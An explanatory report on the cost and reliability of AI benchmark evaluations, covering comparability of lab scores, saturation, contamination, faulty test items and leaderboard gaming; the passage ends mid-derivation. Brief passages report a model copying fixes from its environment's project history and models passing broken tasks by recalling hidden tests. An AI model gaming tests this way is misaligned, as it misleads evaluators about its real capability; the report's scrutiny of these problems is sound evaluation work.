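The price of getting a given score has fallen quickly. Gundlach and colleagues measured this for April 2024 to November 2025 by fitting an equation to the cost of running each benchmark:

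ln(price) = β₀ + β₁ ln(S/(1 − S)) + β₂t

S is the model's score as a fraction, and t is time in years. The term with S straightens the S-shaped score curve, and β₂ measures how the price changes each year for models with the same score. If β₂ is −1.67, for example, the price falls by a factor of e^1.67, or 5.3, each year.

That was their estimate for GPQA Diamond, among models that gave good value at the time. The factor was 11.7 for competition mathematics problems and 4.7 for SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repairs, but the SWE-bench estimate rests on so few models that the data are also consistent with no fall. They attribute most of the decline to more efficient models and software, and the rest to better hardware and competition between sellers.

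*Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* (Cottier, 2025) gave a much wider range, from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues offer several reasons for their lower figures. They counted the cost of running the whole benchmark, whereas the earlier work compared prices per token and so missed the growing number of tokens that models use. They also had almost ten times as many models per benchmark, and their data begin after the first year of the boom, when prices may have fallen unusually fast. The figures from Gundlach and colleagues are the better guide to what an evaluator would pay.

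Over the same period, the cost of running whichever model held the record rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, depending on the benchmark. Each estimate is based on only a few record-holders, so the exact rates are uncertain. In an extreme case in December 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 a task to run its o3 model on ARC-AGI.

Prices can fall while the cost of setting a new record rises. If the price of a given amount of work falls tenfold, but a new record takes 100 times as much work, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one. For GPQA Diamond, about half of the measured progress among good-value models coincided with higher spending, which complicates comparisons between models run on different budgets.

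On September 1, 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that Fable 5.1 had taken the top place in its index but cost 20% more per task than Fable 5, even though Anthropic had cut the price of cached reading by 75%. On September 9, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reported that OpenAI's new model matched Fable 5.1's score at about 40% of the cost.

An evaluator who can wait benefits from the falling price. If the cost of matching Fable 5's score fell five to ten times in a year, a model that matched it in mid-2027 would cost about $1,000 to $2,000 to test. An evaluator who wants to know what the best model can do now has to pay the rising price each time. Cottier argues that waiting is risky because a new ability soon becomes cheap enough for many people to use, which leaves society little time to prepare if nobody pays to test for it early. He estimates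 that thorough and timely testing could cost millions of dollars a year.

### Who can still afford to check

Hugging Face puts the cost of training a frontier model at $50 million to $100 million. A $10,000 test adds at most 0.02% to that. A university group may not be able to afford the same test, and a publishable comparison requires more than one run. Running six models through PaperBench three times each would cost about $171,000 (18 runs at $9,500 each).

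The article also counts journalists and government AI safety institutes among those who run out of money before technical skill. That seems too broad for the institutes, since the article also mentions that the UK's AI Security Institute has run agent tests with millions of steps. Academics can still run static tests on inexpensive models for a few dollars, and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost cents per task even on an index made up largely of agent tasks. But they often cannot check a developer's claims about its most expensive model on long tasks, soon after release and with enough repeats to trust the result.

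Private firms have taken over some of this work. Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5 before its release with Anthropic's cooperation, so buyers had outside scores on launch day. Gundlach and colleagues welcome such firms but object that they keep some information private, including what their tests cost and how prices have changed. The researchers want evaluators to publish the price of every result. Artificial Analysis has since moved in that direction, and by November 2026 its *Comparison of Models* page charted the cost of running the index next to the scores.

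### Sharing results

Evaluators also pay repeatedly for the same information. A developer, a university group and an auditor may each run the same model on the same benchmark and publish only a final percentage. If one of them released the full record of its run, the others could spend their money on new tests or further repeats.

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a common format and a public database for evaluation results. Each record can include who ran the test, how they accessed the model, which settings they used and how they calculated the score. An optional file holds the model's answer to every question or, for an agent, the full record of its actions. By May 2026 the database held more than 200,000 results, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating those runs would cost hundreds of thousands of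 dollars. They call the estimate conservative because it leaves out the extra cost of agent tasks, long reasoning, repeated runs and human labelling.

Models' answers to individual questions are more useful than their final scores. Methods such as tinyBenchmarks require data on which questions each earlier model got right, which can't be recovered from a percentage. Batzner and colleagues used shared answers to estimate the difficulty of individual questions in GPQA Diamond and two other datasets. Researchers can also search old records for failures that the original evaluators were not looking for. But publishing the questions along with the answers makes contamination more likely, so evaluators can share less from benchmarks that depend on secrecy.

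Using each expensive result twice would halve the cost, and by Hugging Face's own figures, filtering agent tasks saves at least as much. This is hard to reconcile with its claim that reusing results would save more than all the methods for shortening benchmarks combined. Unlike filtering, sharing results saves money without discarding any tasks, but someone still has to pay for the first run of each new model.

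The database is also less varied and less complete than its size suggests. About 71% of its runs came from a single source, alphaXiv, a website for reading and discussing research papers. The records for 98% of the results do not identify the service that ran the model, although the same model can give different answers on different services. Only about a quarter of the 31 reporting formats, on average, gave the limit on the length of the model's output. Without such details, a later researcher can reuse a score but may not know which other scores to compare it with.

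## Are scores from different labs comparable?

Readers who cannot afford to rerun a benchmark have to rely on the scores that labs publish, often in announcements written months apart. Two such scores are comparable only if the labs used the same test, ran it in much the same way and spent similar amounts running their models on each task.

### Do labs report the same tests?

Baack and colleagues recorded every benchmark mentioned in the announcements of 139 model releases in 2025 from 11 developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek. They found 231 benchmarks. Of these, 63.2% appeared in the announcements of only one developer, and 38.5% appeared for only one release.

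The most common benchmark was AIME 2025, a set of problems from an American mathematics competition for school students, which appeared in 46.8% of the announcements analysed. If labs chose their tests independently, two announcements picked at random would both include it about 22% of the time. The tenth most common benchmark appeared in 24.5% of announcements and the fifteenth in 16%.

The overlap is somewhat greater than these figures suggest. About three-quarters of the announcements included at least one of the five most popular benchmarks of general knowledge, which include GPQA Diamond and MMLU. The study also left out model cards, the longer technical documents in which labs often publish more results. But two labs can each pick a different test from those five. GPQA Diamond, for example, ranked first in popularity among Western developers and eighth among Chinese ones.

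Labs also describe the same test differently. LiveCodeBench's developers present it as a coding test, but only 53.7% of announcements described it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under reasoning, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". A reader who compares two labs' "reasoning" scores may therefore be comparing a programming test with a science test.

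Labs also stop using tests at different times. OpenAI said in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that contamination was spoiling the benchmark, and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. If one lab switches and another doesn't, they may have no coding score in common.

Some labs print their rivals' scores next to their own, but they may have copied those scores from elsewhere. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The developers took some or all of the comparison scores from other reports in 22 cases. They reran the rival models under one setup in only eight, as Mistral did for Mistral 7B. When a table mixes copied and fresh scores without marking them, readers cannot tell whether a gap comes from the models or from differences in testing.

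### Does everyone run a test the same way?

Epoch AI examined how much each step of a benchmark run could change the result. It began with the prompt and the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of each token is. The instructions are worded differently in each of four popular programs for running GPQA Diamond, and the default temperatures range from 0, which removes nearly all the randomness, to 1.

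Epoch AI tested one of OpenAI's open-weight models with different prompts and temperatures, and the model's average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. That spread is not statistically significant on a test of 198 questions, and Epoch AI saw similar variation without changing the settings. Prompts mattered more for older models, and they still matter for agent tasks.

The **scaffold** has a much larger effect. On the software-repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified, switching scaffolds changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Epoch AI considers the choice of scaffold the most important one an evaluator makes.

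The **environment**, the virtual computer on which an agent works, usually matters less. OpenAI could run only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks for two of its models because of technical problems, while Anthropic ran 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Epoch AI leaves out 16 tasks and estimates that this would change GPT-5 Mini's score on a public leaderboard by only 0.1 points. The environment matters more when it exposes the answers. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes how IQuest-Coder beat much larger models on SWE-bench. Its virtual computer apparently held the full history of each project, including later changes, and the model copied the fixes from there.

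Using a second model as the judge adds variation to the scores. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 full runs of one unchanged configuration on LiveMCPBench, a set of 95 tasks that require tools. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. Part of the variation came from the agent, which worked differently each time, and the rest came from the judge, which wrote new marking criteria for every run. With that standard deviation, two single runs of the same model would typically differ by about six points.

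A model's score can also depend on the API, the interface through which an evaluator's program sends requests to the model. OpenAI reported gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from using its own Responses API, and the Chinese developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on τ-bench between its own interface and the standard one.

Companies that host the same open-weight model don't all run it equally well. Epoch AI found that some cut answers short, allowed fewer tokens than they advertised or returned errors. One ignored the setting for how long the model should reason, so the model performed the same at all three levels. The Decoder read Epoch AI's charts as showing that GLM-4.6's score on GPQA Diamond ranged from around 80% with the best hosts to below 40% with the worst. Epoch AI's published scores should vary less, because it normally retries until the errors are gone, whereas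 in this experiment it marked a question as wrong if the request still failed after three retries. Problems were more common with newer models than with established ones, and the newer models are the ones people most want to compare.

### Same model, different score

Epoch AI's own results changed when it improved its setup. According to the change log in its *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI upgraded the scaffold, environments and token limits together on February 12, 2026, then retested key models. Their scores improved significantly, although the models were no better at fixing bugs. The log doesn't include the size of the improvement or which change caused it. Epoch AI gave the new setup a new version number, and its default chart now excludes earlier results. Anyone who compared an old score with a new one would have mistaken part of the upgrade's effect for AI progress.

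Some models gain more than others from a better setup, so the choice of setup can change how models rank. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, tested models on the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro using Terminus-2, a version of Terminal-Bench's plain scaffold. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* lists the results next to the labs' own figures.

| Model | CAIS, plain scaffold | CAIS, OpenAI's Codex scaffold | Developer's own report |
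|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7% | Not tested | 53.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |

GPT-5.4 led Opus 4.6 by 4.3 points in the labs' own figures but trailed it by 6.2 points on the plain scaffold. A gap between two separate scores on 731 tasks has to be about five points to be statistically significant, so only the 6.2-point gap is significant.

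The second ranking isn't necessarily the right one. OpenAI's models do better with Codex, by 25 points in the case of GPT-5. Most programmers who use these models also use a scaffold designed for them, so the plain one may understate the performance they get. Testing models in a common scaffold shows which does better with the same simple tools. But someone choosing between Codex and Claude Code would want to see each model in its own scaffold, even though differences between the scaffolds would then affect the scores.

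### When can readers trust a lab's own score?

With this much freedom, labs could be choosing settings that raise their models' scores. Epoch AI checked for this on GPQA Diamond by taking one leading model from each of eight developers and comparing the published score with its own runs. None of the differences was statistically significant. GPT-5 scored 85.7% according to OpenAI and 84.5% according to Epoch AI, and for DeepSeek R1 the figures were 71.5% and 71.7%. The largest gap in a lab's favour was 2.8 points, for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick.

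The check could have missed modest inflation. Epoch AI's standard errors ran from 2.0 to 3.2 points, so a lab could have overstated its score by about four to six points and still passed. The check was more lenient still because those errors include chance variation in which questions are on the test, even though the labs and Epoch AI used the same questions. Seven of the eight developers had published their own scores (for Mistral, Epoch AI used an outside score that the company endorsed), and those seven averaged 1.1 points higher than Epoch AI's. A gap that small could easily be chance and would rarely matter to a reader.

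*How We Built This*, a page from a research project that compares labs' scores with outside measurements, also describes 0.2 points as a typical average overstatement in labs' scores. The project had enough data for only 15 benchmarks, and an audit found 27 problems with its methods, so this is weak additional evidence.

Scores sometimes differ even on GPQA Diamond, where Anthropic's and Epoch AI's results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet are ten points apart. Agreement seems to be less common on other tests. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) analysed about 102,000 published results on 635 benchmarks. Where more than one organisation had reported a score for the same model and measure, the scores differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases. Some of those organisations probably used different settings on purpose, so this doesn't show that half of them were wrong, but readers can't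 assume that scores from different organisations will match.

Usually only one party has reported a model's score on a given benchmark, so there is no second score to check it against. Reuel and colleagues found this for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. In 96.5% of cases, the report also left out at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test.

A lab's own score is fairly safe to compare with other labs' scores when the test consists of short questions with a fixed answer key, the model has enough tokens to finish its answers, and the gap to the next model is larger than a few points. GPQA Diamond meets the first two conditions. A published score on an agent benchmark or a test graded by a model is the result of one particular setup, so it may be honestly reported and still not be comparable with another lab's.

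### A score depends on spending

A model can score higher if it can use more tokens, even when the prompt, scaffold and scoring rule are identical. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks with larger token budgets than evaluators normally allow. The table shows the average gain from the larger budget.

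| Benchmark | Usual budget per attempt (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and gains on it varied widely between models. The models could also submit many answers to the same task, and a task counted as solved if any answer was right. In half of the runs, the model learned whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the average gain was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. Someone asking a model a new question could not normally tell which of its answers was right.

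Newer models tended to make better use of a large budget. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, stopped improving relatively early, while later ones generally kept improving. A test that stops every model at a small budget can therefore understate the difference between generations of models.

In a July 2026 note, METR describes a model's performance as a curve, s(x), where s is the score and x is the amount spent, whether in money, tokens or time. A published score is usually one point on that curve. The note discusses several ways to choose what to report, including these:

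- **Score at a fixed budget** is s(x) for the same x for every model. It works well if the models stop improving at a fairly low budget. If they are still improving, the result depends on where the evaluator happened to set the limit.
- **Score at the plateau** is the score at which more spending no longer helps much. It comes closest to what the model can do when money is no object, but some curves have no plateau within any budget that evaluators can afford.
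- **Cost at a fixed score** is the least a model has to spend to reach a chosen score. It is useful for tracking prices, but a model that never reaches the score has no cost to report.

Take two invented models, A and B, whose scores depend on how much they may spend on each task. Neither improves beyond $100.

| Budget per task | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 40% | 20% |
| $1 | 55% | 45% |
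| $10 | 60% | 70% |
| $100 | 60% | 75% |

A leads by ten points with a budget of $1 per task, but B leads by ten with $10 and by 15 once their scores plateau. A is the cheaper way to reach a score of 55%, because it needs $1 per task and B needs about $2.50 (assuming B's score rises steadily with each doubling of the budget). Only B can reach 70%, which takes $10 per task.

If A's developer published the $1 scores and B's developer published the $10 scores, each could truthfully claim a ten-point lead. If each published only its own model's score, readers would see 55% for A and 70% for B, a 15-point gap that doesn't appear at either budget.

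The part of the curve that matters depends on the use. A company with a million routine documents to process may care most about the $1 row. A government that wants to know what a well-funded attacker could do with a model needs the bottom row. McFadyen and colleagues point out that the low-spending end is also relevant to misuse, since it indicates what people with little money could do.

### What would make scores comparable?

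**Independent runs** let one evaluator test every model, including those whose labs never reported a score on the benchmark. In *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, Willison (2026) welcomed results from SWE-bench's developers, who had tested a new set of models, because the labs had not reported the scores themselves. Labs still rarely include such runs in their own publications, and only eight of the 40 reports in *The novelty exposed* included any third-party test.

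An independent run costs more than the price of the model's tokens. For SWE-Bench Pro, CAIS had to build 731 virtual environments, which took up 2.3 terabytes, and gave each task eight processors. If every task had run to its 100-minute time limit, the agents alone would have used about 9,700 processor-hours. Epoch AI had a similar problem with the original SWE-bench, where evaluators who used temporary cloud computers had to rebuild the environments for every run. For open-weight models, evaluators also spend time and money finding a host that works properly.

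One run may not be enough either. On a test as noisy as LiveMCPBench, where a single run's score has a standard error of 5.4 points from run-to-run variation, an evaluator would need to average about 29 runs to reduce that error to one point.

**Fixed settings** remove differences that have nothing to do with the model. On one of its leaderboards, SWE-bench uses the same small scaffold for every model and numbers each version of the scaffold. Its developers make general repairs but do not tune the setup for higher scores. The scaffold adds almost nothing to the cost of a run, but when it changes, the evaluator has to pay to retest old models or drop them from the comparison. Epoch AI retested some and dropped others. Testing every model in both a common scaffold and its developer's preferred one would answer more questions but roughly double the cost.

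Labs could also publish their settings, which would take very little effort because they already know what they used. Yet where both a developer and an outsider had reported the same result, Reuel and colleagues found that the developers had disclosed none of the basic settings and the outsiders had disclosed 16.6% of them.

Published curves of score against token budget would let readers choose the budget that matches their own use. An evaluator can produce a whole curve from runs at one large budget. McFadyen and colleagues gave each model such a budget and recorded how many tokens it had used when it first reached its best score on a task, which also yields the results for all smaller budgets. METR cautions that this is accurate only if the model would have worked in the same way under a smaller limit. An agent may plan differently with a smaller budget, as a person does with less time.

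Evaluators still have to do the large run, and the number of tokens it requires depends on the benchmark. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget was 78 times the usual one. Across all five benchmarks, the limits allowed one model to use up to 5.5 billion tokens in a single pass, and the researchers made ten passes with each model, although many attempts ended well before the limit. The larger budget is easier to justify on tests where scores are still rising with more tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, 14 million extra tokens per attempt added only 0.3 points, so an evaluator using that setup could stop at the usual budget with very little effect on the score.

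## Why do benchmarks stop being informative?

Even if every lab ran a benchmark under identical settings, its scores would gradually become less informative. Models get close to the maximum score, learn some of the answers in training, or lose marks on flawed questions. Developers also tune their models to the tests that attract attention. These problems often occur together, but they need different remedies, each of which has drawbacks.

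### Saturation

The slope of the score curve determines how much precision a benchmark loses near its ceiling. At a score of p, the slope is

dp/dC = a p(1 − p)

To convert an error in the score into an error in capability, divide it by this slope. The standard error of the score is √(p(1 − p)/n), so the standard error of the capability estimate is

SE of C = 1/(a√(n p(1 − p)))

As an example, we use a benchmark with 198 questions, the same number as GPQA Diamond, and an illustrative steepness of 3. We assume that frontier models gain 0.55 units of capability a year on the same scale.

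| Score | Standard error (capability units) | Equivalent in frontier progress |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.047 | About 1 month |
| 95% | 0.109 | About 2.4 months |
| 99% | 0.238 | About 5 months |

These units differ from the ECI's, but the last column would be the same in any units because it depends only on the steepness multiplied by the yearly gain.

On a benchmark with 198 questions, one more correct answer at a score of 50% raises a model's capability estimate by four or five days' worth of progress. Going from 196 correct answers to 197 raises it by about five months' worth. A model that answers all 198 correctly has no finite estimate.

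The calculation assumes that the questions are independent draws from a larger pool, that the benchmark's difficulty and steepness are known exactly, and that the curve runs from 0% to 100%. The last assumption does not hold for multiple-choice tests such as GPQA Diamond. The formula is also only approximate at 99%, where the model has made two mistakes. Real estimates near the ceiling are probably less certain than the table shows.

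Epoch AI says benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, but some approach that point faster. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam have risen more slowly. OpenAI's o1 scored 8.0% and GPT-5 scored 25.3%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 40.4% in tests published in February 2026, about a year after the benchmark's release.

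*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 text benchmarks for saturation. For each benchmark, it compared the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the uncertainty in that gap. By this measure, 29 of the benchmarks were highly saturated. The share was 43% among benchmarks released in the past two years and 55% among those more than five years old, a difference that could be due to chance.

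The count of 29 depends heavily on how the researchers adjusted for benchmark size. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating the results, they treated a benchmark of n questions as if it had only √n, so GPQA Diamond's 198 questions counted as about 14. Using the full number of questions reduces the uncertainty, and fewer benchmarks then count as saturated. Only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five saturation categories after this change, although their order from most to least saturated remained similar.

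Akhtar and colleagues also found that benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, and they recommend larger test sets. The finding follows partly from their formula, in which more questions reduce uncertainty and therefore saturation for the same gap. Adding questions is also inefficient when scores are near 100%. An evaluator who uses 198 questions to measure a model that scores 50% would need about 5,000 questions of the same difficulty to measure one that scores 99% with equal precision.

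Harder questions work better, but they start a new series of scores. Older models may get nearly all the new questions wrong, so researchers need models with useful scores on both tests to join the two series. Developers can instead mix easy and hard questions, which makes the curve less steep. The benchmark then lasts longer but is less precise for models near the midpoint. If the steepness in the example above fell from 3 to 1.5, the standard error for the model at 99% would shrink from about five months of progress to less than four, while the standard error for a model at the midpoint would double from one month to two.

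If a test covers a well-defined task and its questions are sound, saturation at near-perfect scores may simply mean that models have mastered the task.

### Contamination

Researchers can measure how much contamination inflates scores by writing new questions of the same kind and difficulty and seeing how far scores fall. Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI did this in 2024 for GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The worst-affected models scored about eight percentage points lower on the new set, GSM1k, than on the original. The leading models of the time showed little sign of a drop.

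More recent evidence comes from the February 2026 post in which OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark's tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects whose bug reports and fixes are public, so a developer can easily train on them by accident. To test for this, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the description, tests and correct fix for each task, then had it spend 15 turns trying to get those details from one of three models: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash. A judge model rated how much each reply revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away.

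All three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash produced the new rule for checking usernames that a programmer had written to fix the bug.

This test showed that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how many points they gained from this, because a model that remembers a fix might have been able to work it out anyway. However, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a setting called edit_only, which the task description did not ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning shows that it remembered the setting from around version 4.1 of Django, the software it was repairing. It could have learned this from Django's release notes without seeing the benchmark, but the knowledge still helped it pass the hidden tests.

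Keeping the questions private makes contamination much less likely. Humanity's Last Exam published 2,500 questions and held back others to check whether models do suspiciously well on the public ones. For a model that scores about 80%, this check needs roughly 500 questions in each set to distinguish a five-point gap from chance.

SWE-Bench Pro combines several defences against contamination. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* describes a private set built from startups' code, along with public and held-out sets built from open-source code. The open-source code has licences such as the GPL, which can require people who distribute software based on it to share their own source code. The developers expected this to discourage labs from training on the code. OpenAI's contamination test still found some cases on SWE-Bench Pro, but they were rarer and milder, and no model reproduced a complete fix word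 for word.

Outsiders can't check a private benchmark's questions. They have to trust that the answers are right and that the owner treats every developer equally. The questions also become less private when an evaluator tests a commercial model, because they pass through the developer's servers.

Akhtar and colleagues found that private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones. This is weak evidence against keeping benchmarks private, partly because only four of the 60 benchmarks they studied were private. A model can also reach the top of a private benchmark by getting better at the task, which privacy isn't meant to prevent.

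Another option is to keep replacing the questions, ideally with material published after the developer finished training the model. Baack and colleagues note that such tests are more complicated to build and that evaluators have to rerun old models to compare them with new ones. This may be impossible if a developer has withdrawn an old model. Test makers also have to publish quickly, because a benchmark that circulates before its official release can enter training data, and the main AI conferences usually take five or six months from submission deadline to publication.

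### Faulty questions

Some benchmark questions have wrong answers in the key, and some coding tasks have tests that reject correct code. These faults matter more as models improve. Suppose the key is wrong for 4% of a benchmark's questions and a model scores 95%. If the model answered all the faulty questions correctly, those questions account for four-fifths of its apparent mistakes.

Humanity's Last Exam was especially exposed to this problem because of how its developers chose questions. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe a $500,000 prize fund for contributors in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Questions went to human reviewers only if leading models failed them. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 such questions.

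Models also appear to fail a question when its official answer is wrong. If 3% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong official answer and the models appeared to fail every one, those questions would make up 16% of the 13,000 that got through. Reviewers had to catch these errors, but they spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer fully, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

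*About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, used a literature-search agent and independent experts to check the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. FutureHouse estimated that published research directly contradicted 29% of the official answers, with a margin of error of 3.7 percentage points. About half of the answers had support in the literature, and the remaining fifth or so depended on interpretation.

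The benchmark's developers responded with their own check, which they added to the preprint *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025). Their experts disagreed with 18% of the answers in a subset centred on health, biology and chemistry, or 25% under a procedure closer to FutureHouse's. So the two sides differed less about the questions than about how many experts must agree before an answer counts as wrong.

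A larger review came from Alibaba. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) sorted all 2,500 questions with help from experts and AI models. They accepted 668 unchanged, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Many of the repairs affected only the answer's explanation, which evaluators do not score.

One faulty question was about speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each token. It asked how often the second model would accept a token if both were the same model. The official answer was less than 100% of the time, because of small numerical differences between computer operations. In theory the answer is exactly 100%, so a model that understood the technique would have been marked wrong.

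| Model | Original questions | Revised questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% |

The repairs raised every model's score but did not change the ranking of the seven models in the full results. Some gaps narrowed, including Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2, which fell from 7.1 points to 4.9. The original scores were therefore a better guide to which model was ahead than to how much the models knew. The revised scores may be slightly too high, because AI models helped to find and repair the faults, and their suggestions could have moved some official answers closer to those that models tend to give.

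Coding benchmarks have a similar problem with hidden tests. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, choosing those that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. It found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In one, the model had to change a program that draws diagrams of code so that it recognised an extra kind of label. The tests required a function called get_annotation, but the description never mentioned that name, so a working fix that used another name would fail.

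OpenAI picked tasks that models found difficult, so the 59.4% fault rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of all 500. If models could pass them only with inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most 83.6%. The record at the time was 80.9%, which would have left 2.7 percentage points for improvement.

Later in 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro after auditing that benchmark too. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of these broken, and a separate team of software engineers judged 249 broken. In one task, according to The Decoder, the instructions specified one space but the hidden test required two.

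The audit also casts doubt on the 80.3% record. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound. A score of 80.3% means passing 587 tasks, so the record-holding model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. About 30 of the broken tasks had tests that checked too little, so incomplete work could pass. To pass any of the others, the model presumably guessed or remembered what the tests required, unless the audit misjudged those tasks.

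*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that every leaderboard publish an audit trail with the results of any audits, checks for leaked answers, the unstated requirements in the tests, and a second score on a cleaned subset of tasks. This is probably the most practical remedy, because evaluators who have saved each model's result on every task can calculate the second score without running anything again. If they repair tasks instead of removing them, they have to rerun the old models.

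Removing tasks makes scores modestly less precise. Cutting SWE-Bench Pro from 731 tasks to 531 would increase the sampling error by about 17%. Finding the faulty tasks takes a lot of work. To create SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks, and dozens of faulty ones still got through. The later audit required at least six engineers for each of the 138 tasks. OpenAI says AI agents now make such checks much easier.

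Auditors also have to look at tasks that models pass. OpenAI selected tasks that o3 often failed, so it was likely to find tests that were too strict. It could not have found overly lenient tests among the tasks that o3 always passed, because it didn't audit those tasks.

### Optimisation for the test

A developer can raise a score without seeing any of the questions by training a model on similar tasks, teaching it the expected format, or trying several versions and publishing the best result. Baack and colleagues connect this to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. Some of this work makes models more useful, but if a developer concentrates on the kinds of tasks in popular tests, its models' scores will rise faster than their ability at other tasks.

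Preference leaderboards make this particularly easy. Kearns bases his criticism of Chatbot Arena on *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper by Singh and colleagues. They found that the site let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 versions privately before it released Llama 4.

Picking the best of many scores raises the published number even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose 27 versions have the same true rating and each measured rating has a standard error of 10 points. On average, the highest of the 27 will be about 20 points above the true rating, while a company that submits one version gets no such boost. A 20-point lead corresponds to winning 53% of votes instead of 50%, which is small but can change the order of closely matched models.

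In practice the versions differ, so part of the winner's lead is real, and the company has learned which version voters prefer. Voters may prefer it because its answers are the best, or because its length, tone or formatting appeals to them when they compare two replies.

Chatbot Arena's operators replied that private testing was open to all developers, and that if one company chose to submit more models than another, the second had not been treated unfairly. They also argued against publishing scores for unreleased versions, since the public could not try those models. Their reply is a better answer to the charge of favouritism than to the statistical objection, because equal access does not remove the boost that companies get from running more private tests.

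The operators could remove the part of the boost that comes from luck by discarding the votes from private testing and rating the chosen version only on new votes. A precise rating would then take longer. New votes would not remove an advantage that came from tuning a model to voters' tastes. Limiting the number of private versions would help with that, but it would also give developers less feedback before release.

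On tests with an answer key, evaluators can try to give every model the same preparation, as in the study of GSM8K and MathQA. This requires training the models, which evaluators can do with open-weight models but usually not with the leading commercial ones.

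## How are many benchmarks combined into one long trend?

Most benchmarks separate the best models for only a few years, so a longer record of AI progress has to join several of them. A simple average can't do this, because it falls whether the tests get harder or the models get worse. The Decoder reported that the top score in Artificial Analysis's index fell from 73 to 50 when version 4.0 replaced three older tests with new ones. The models had not become worse, but the new tests were harder.

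Ho and colleagues estimated the models' capabilities and the benchmarks' difficulties together, using 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks from Epoch AI's database. About four-fifths of the possible model-benchmark pairs had no score. Epoch AI had measured some of the scores under consistent settings. The rest came from outside sources, which often used different scaffolds for different models. The researchers left out any model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because so few scores provide little information about how the benchmarks relate to one another.

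### How shared models link two tests

The method relies on the score curve, which gives a model's expected score from its capability C and the benchmark's difficulty D and steepness a. Ho and colleagues estimated a capability of 1.60 for GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5. The table shows the scores the curve predicts for both models on two invented tests, each with a steepness of 3.

| Difficulty of the test | GPT-4 (1.60) | GPT-5 (2.65) |
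|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23% | 88% |
| 0 | 99.2% | Almost 100% |

For GPT-4 on the harder test, a(C − D) is 3 × (1.60 − 2), or −1.2, and 1/(1 + exp(1.2)) is 23%.

Researchers start with the scores, so they have to work backwards. Rearranging the curve gives

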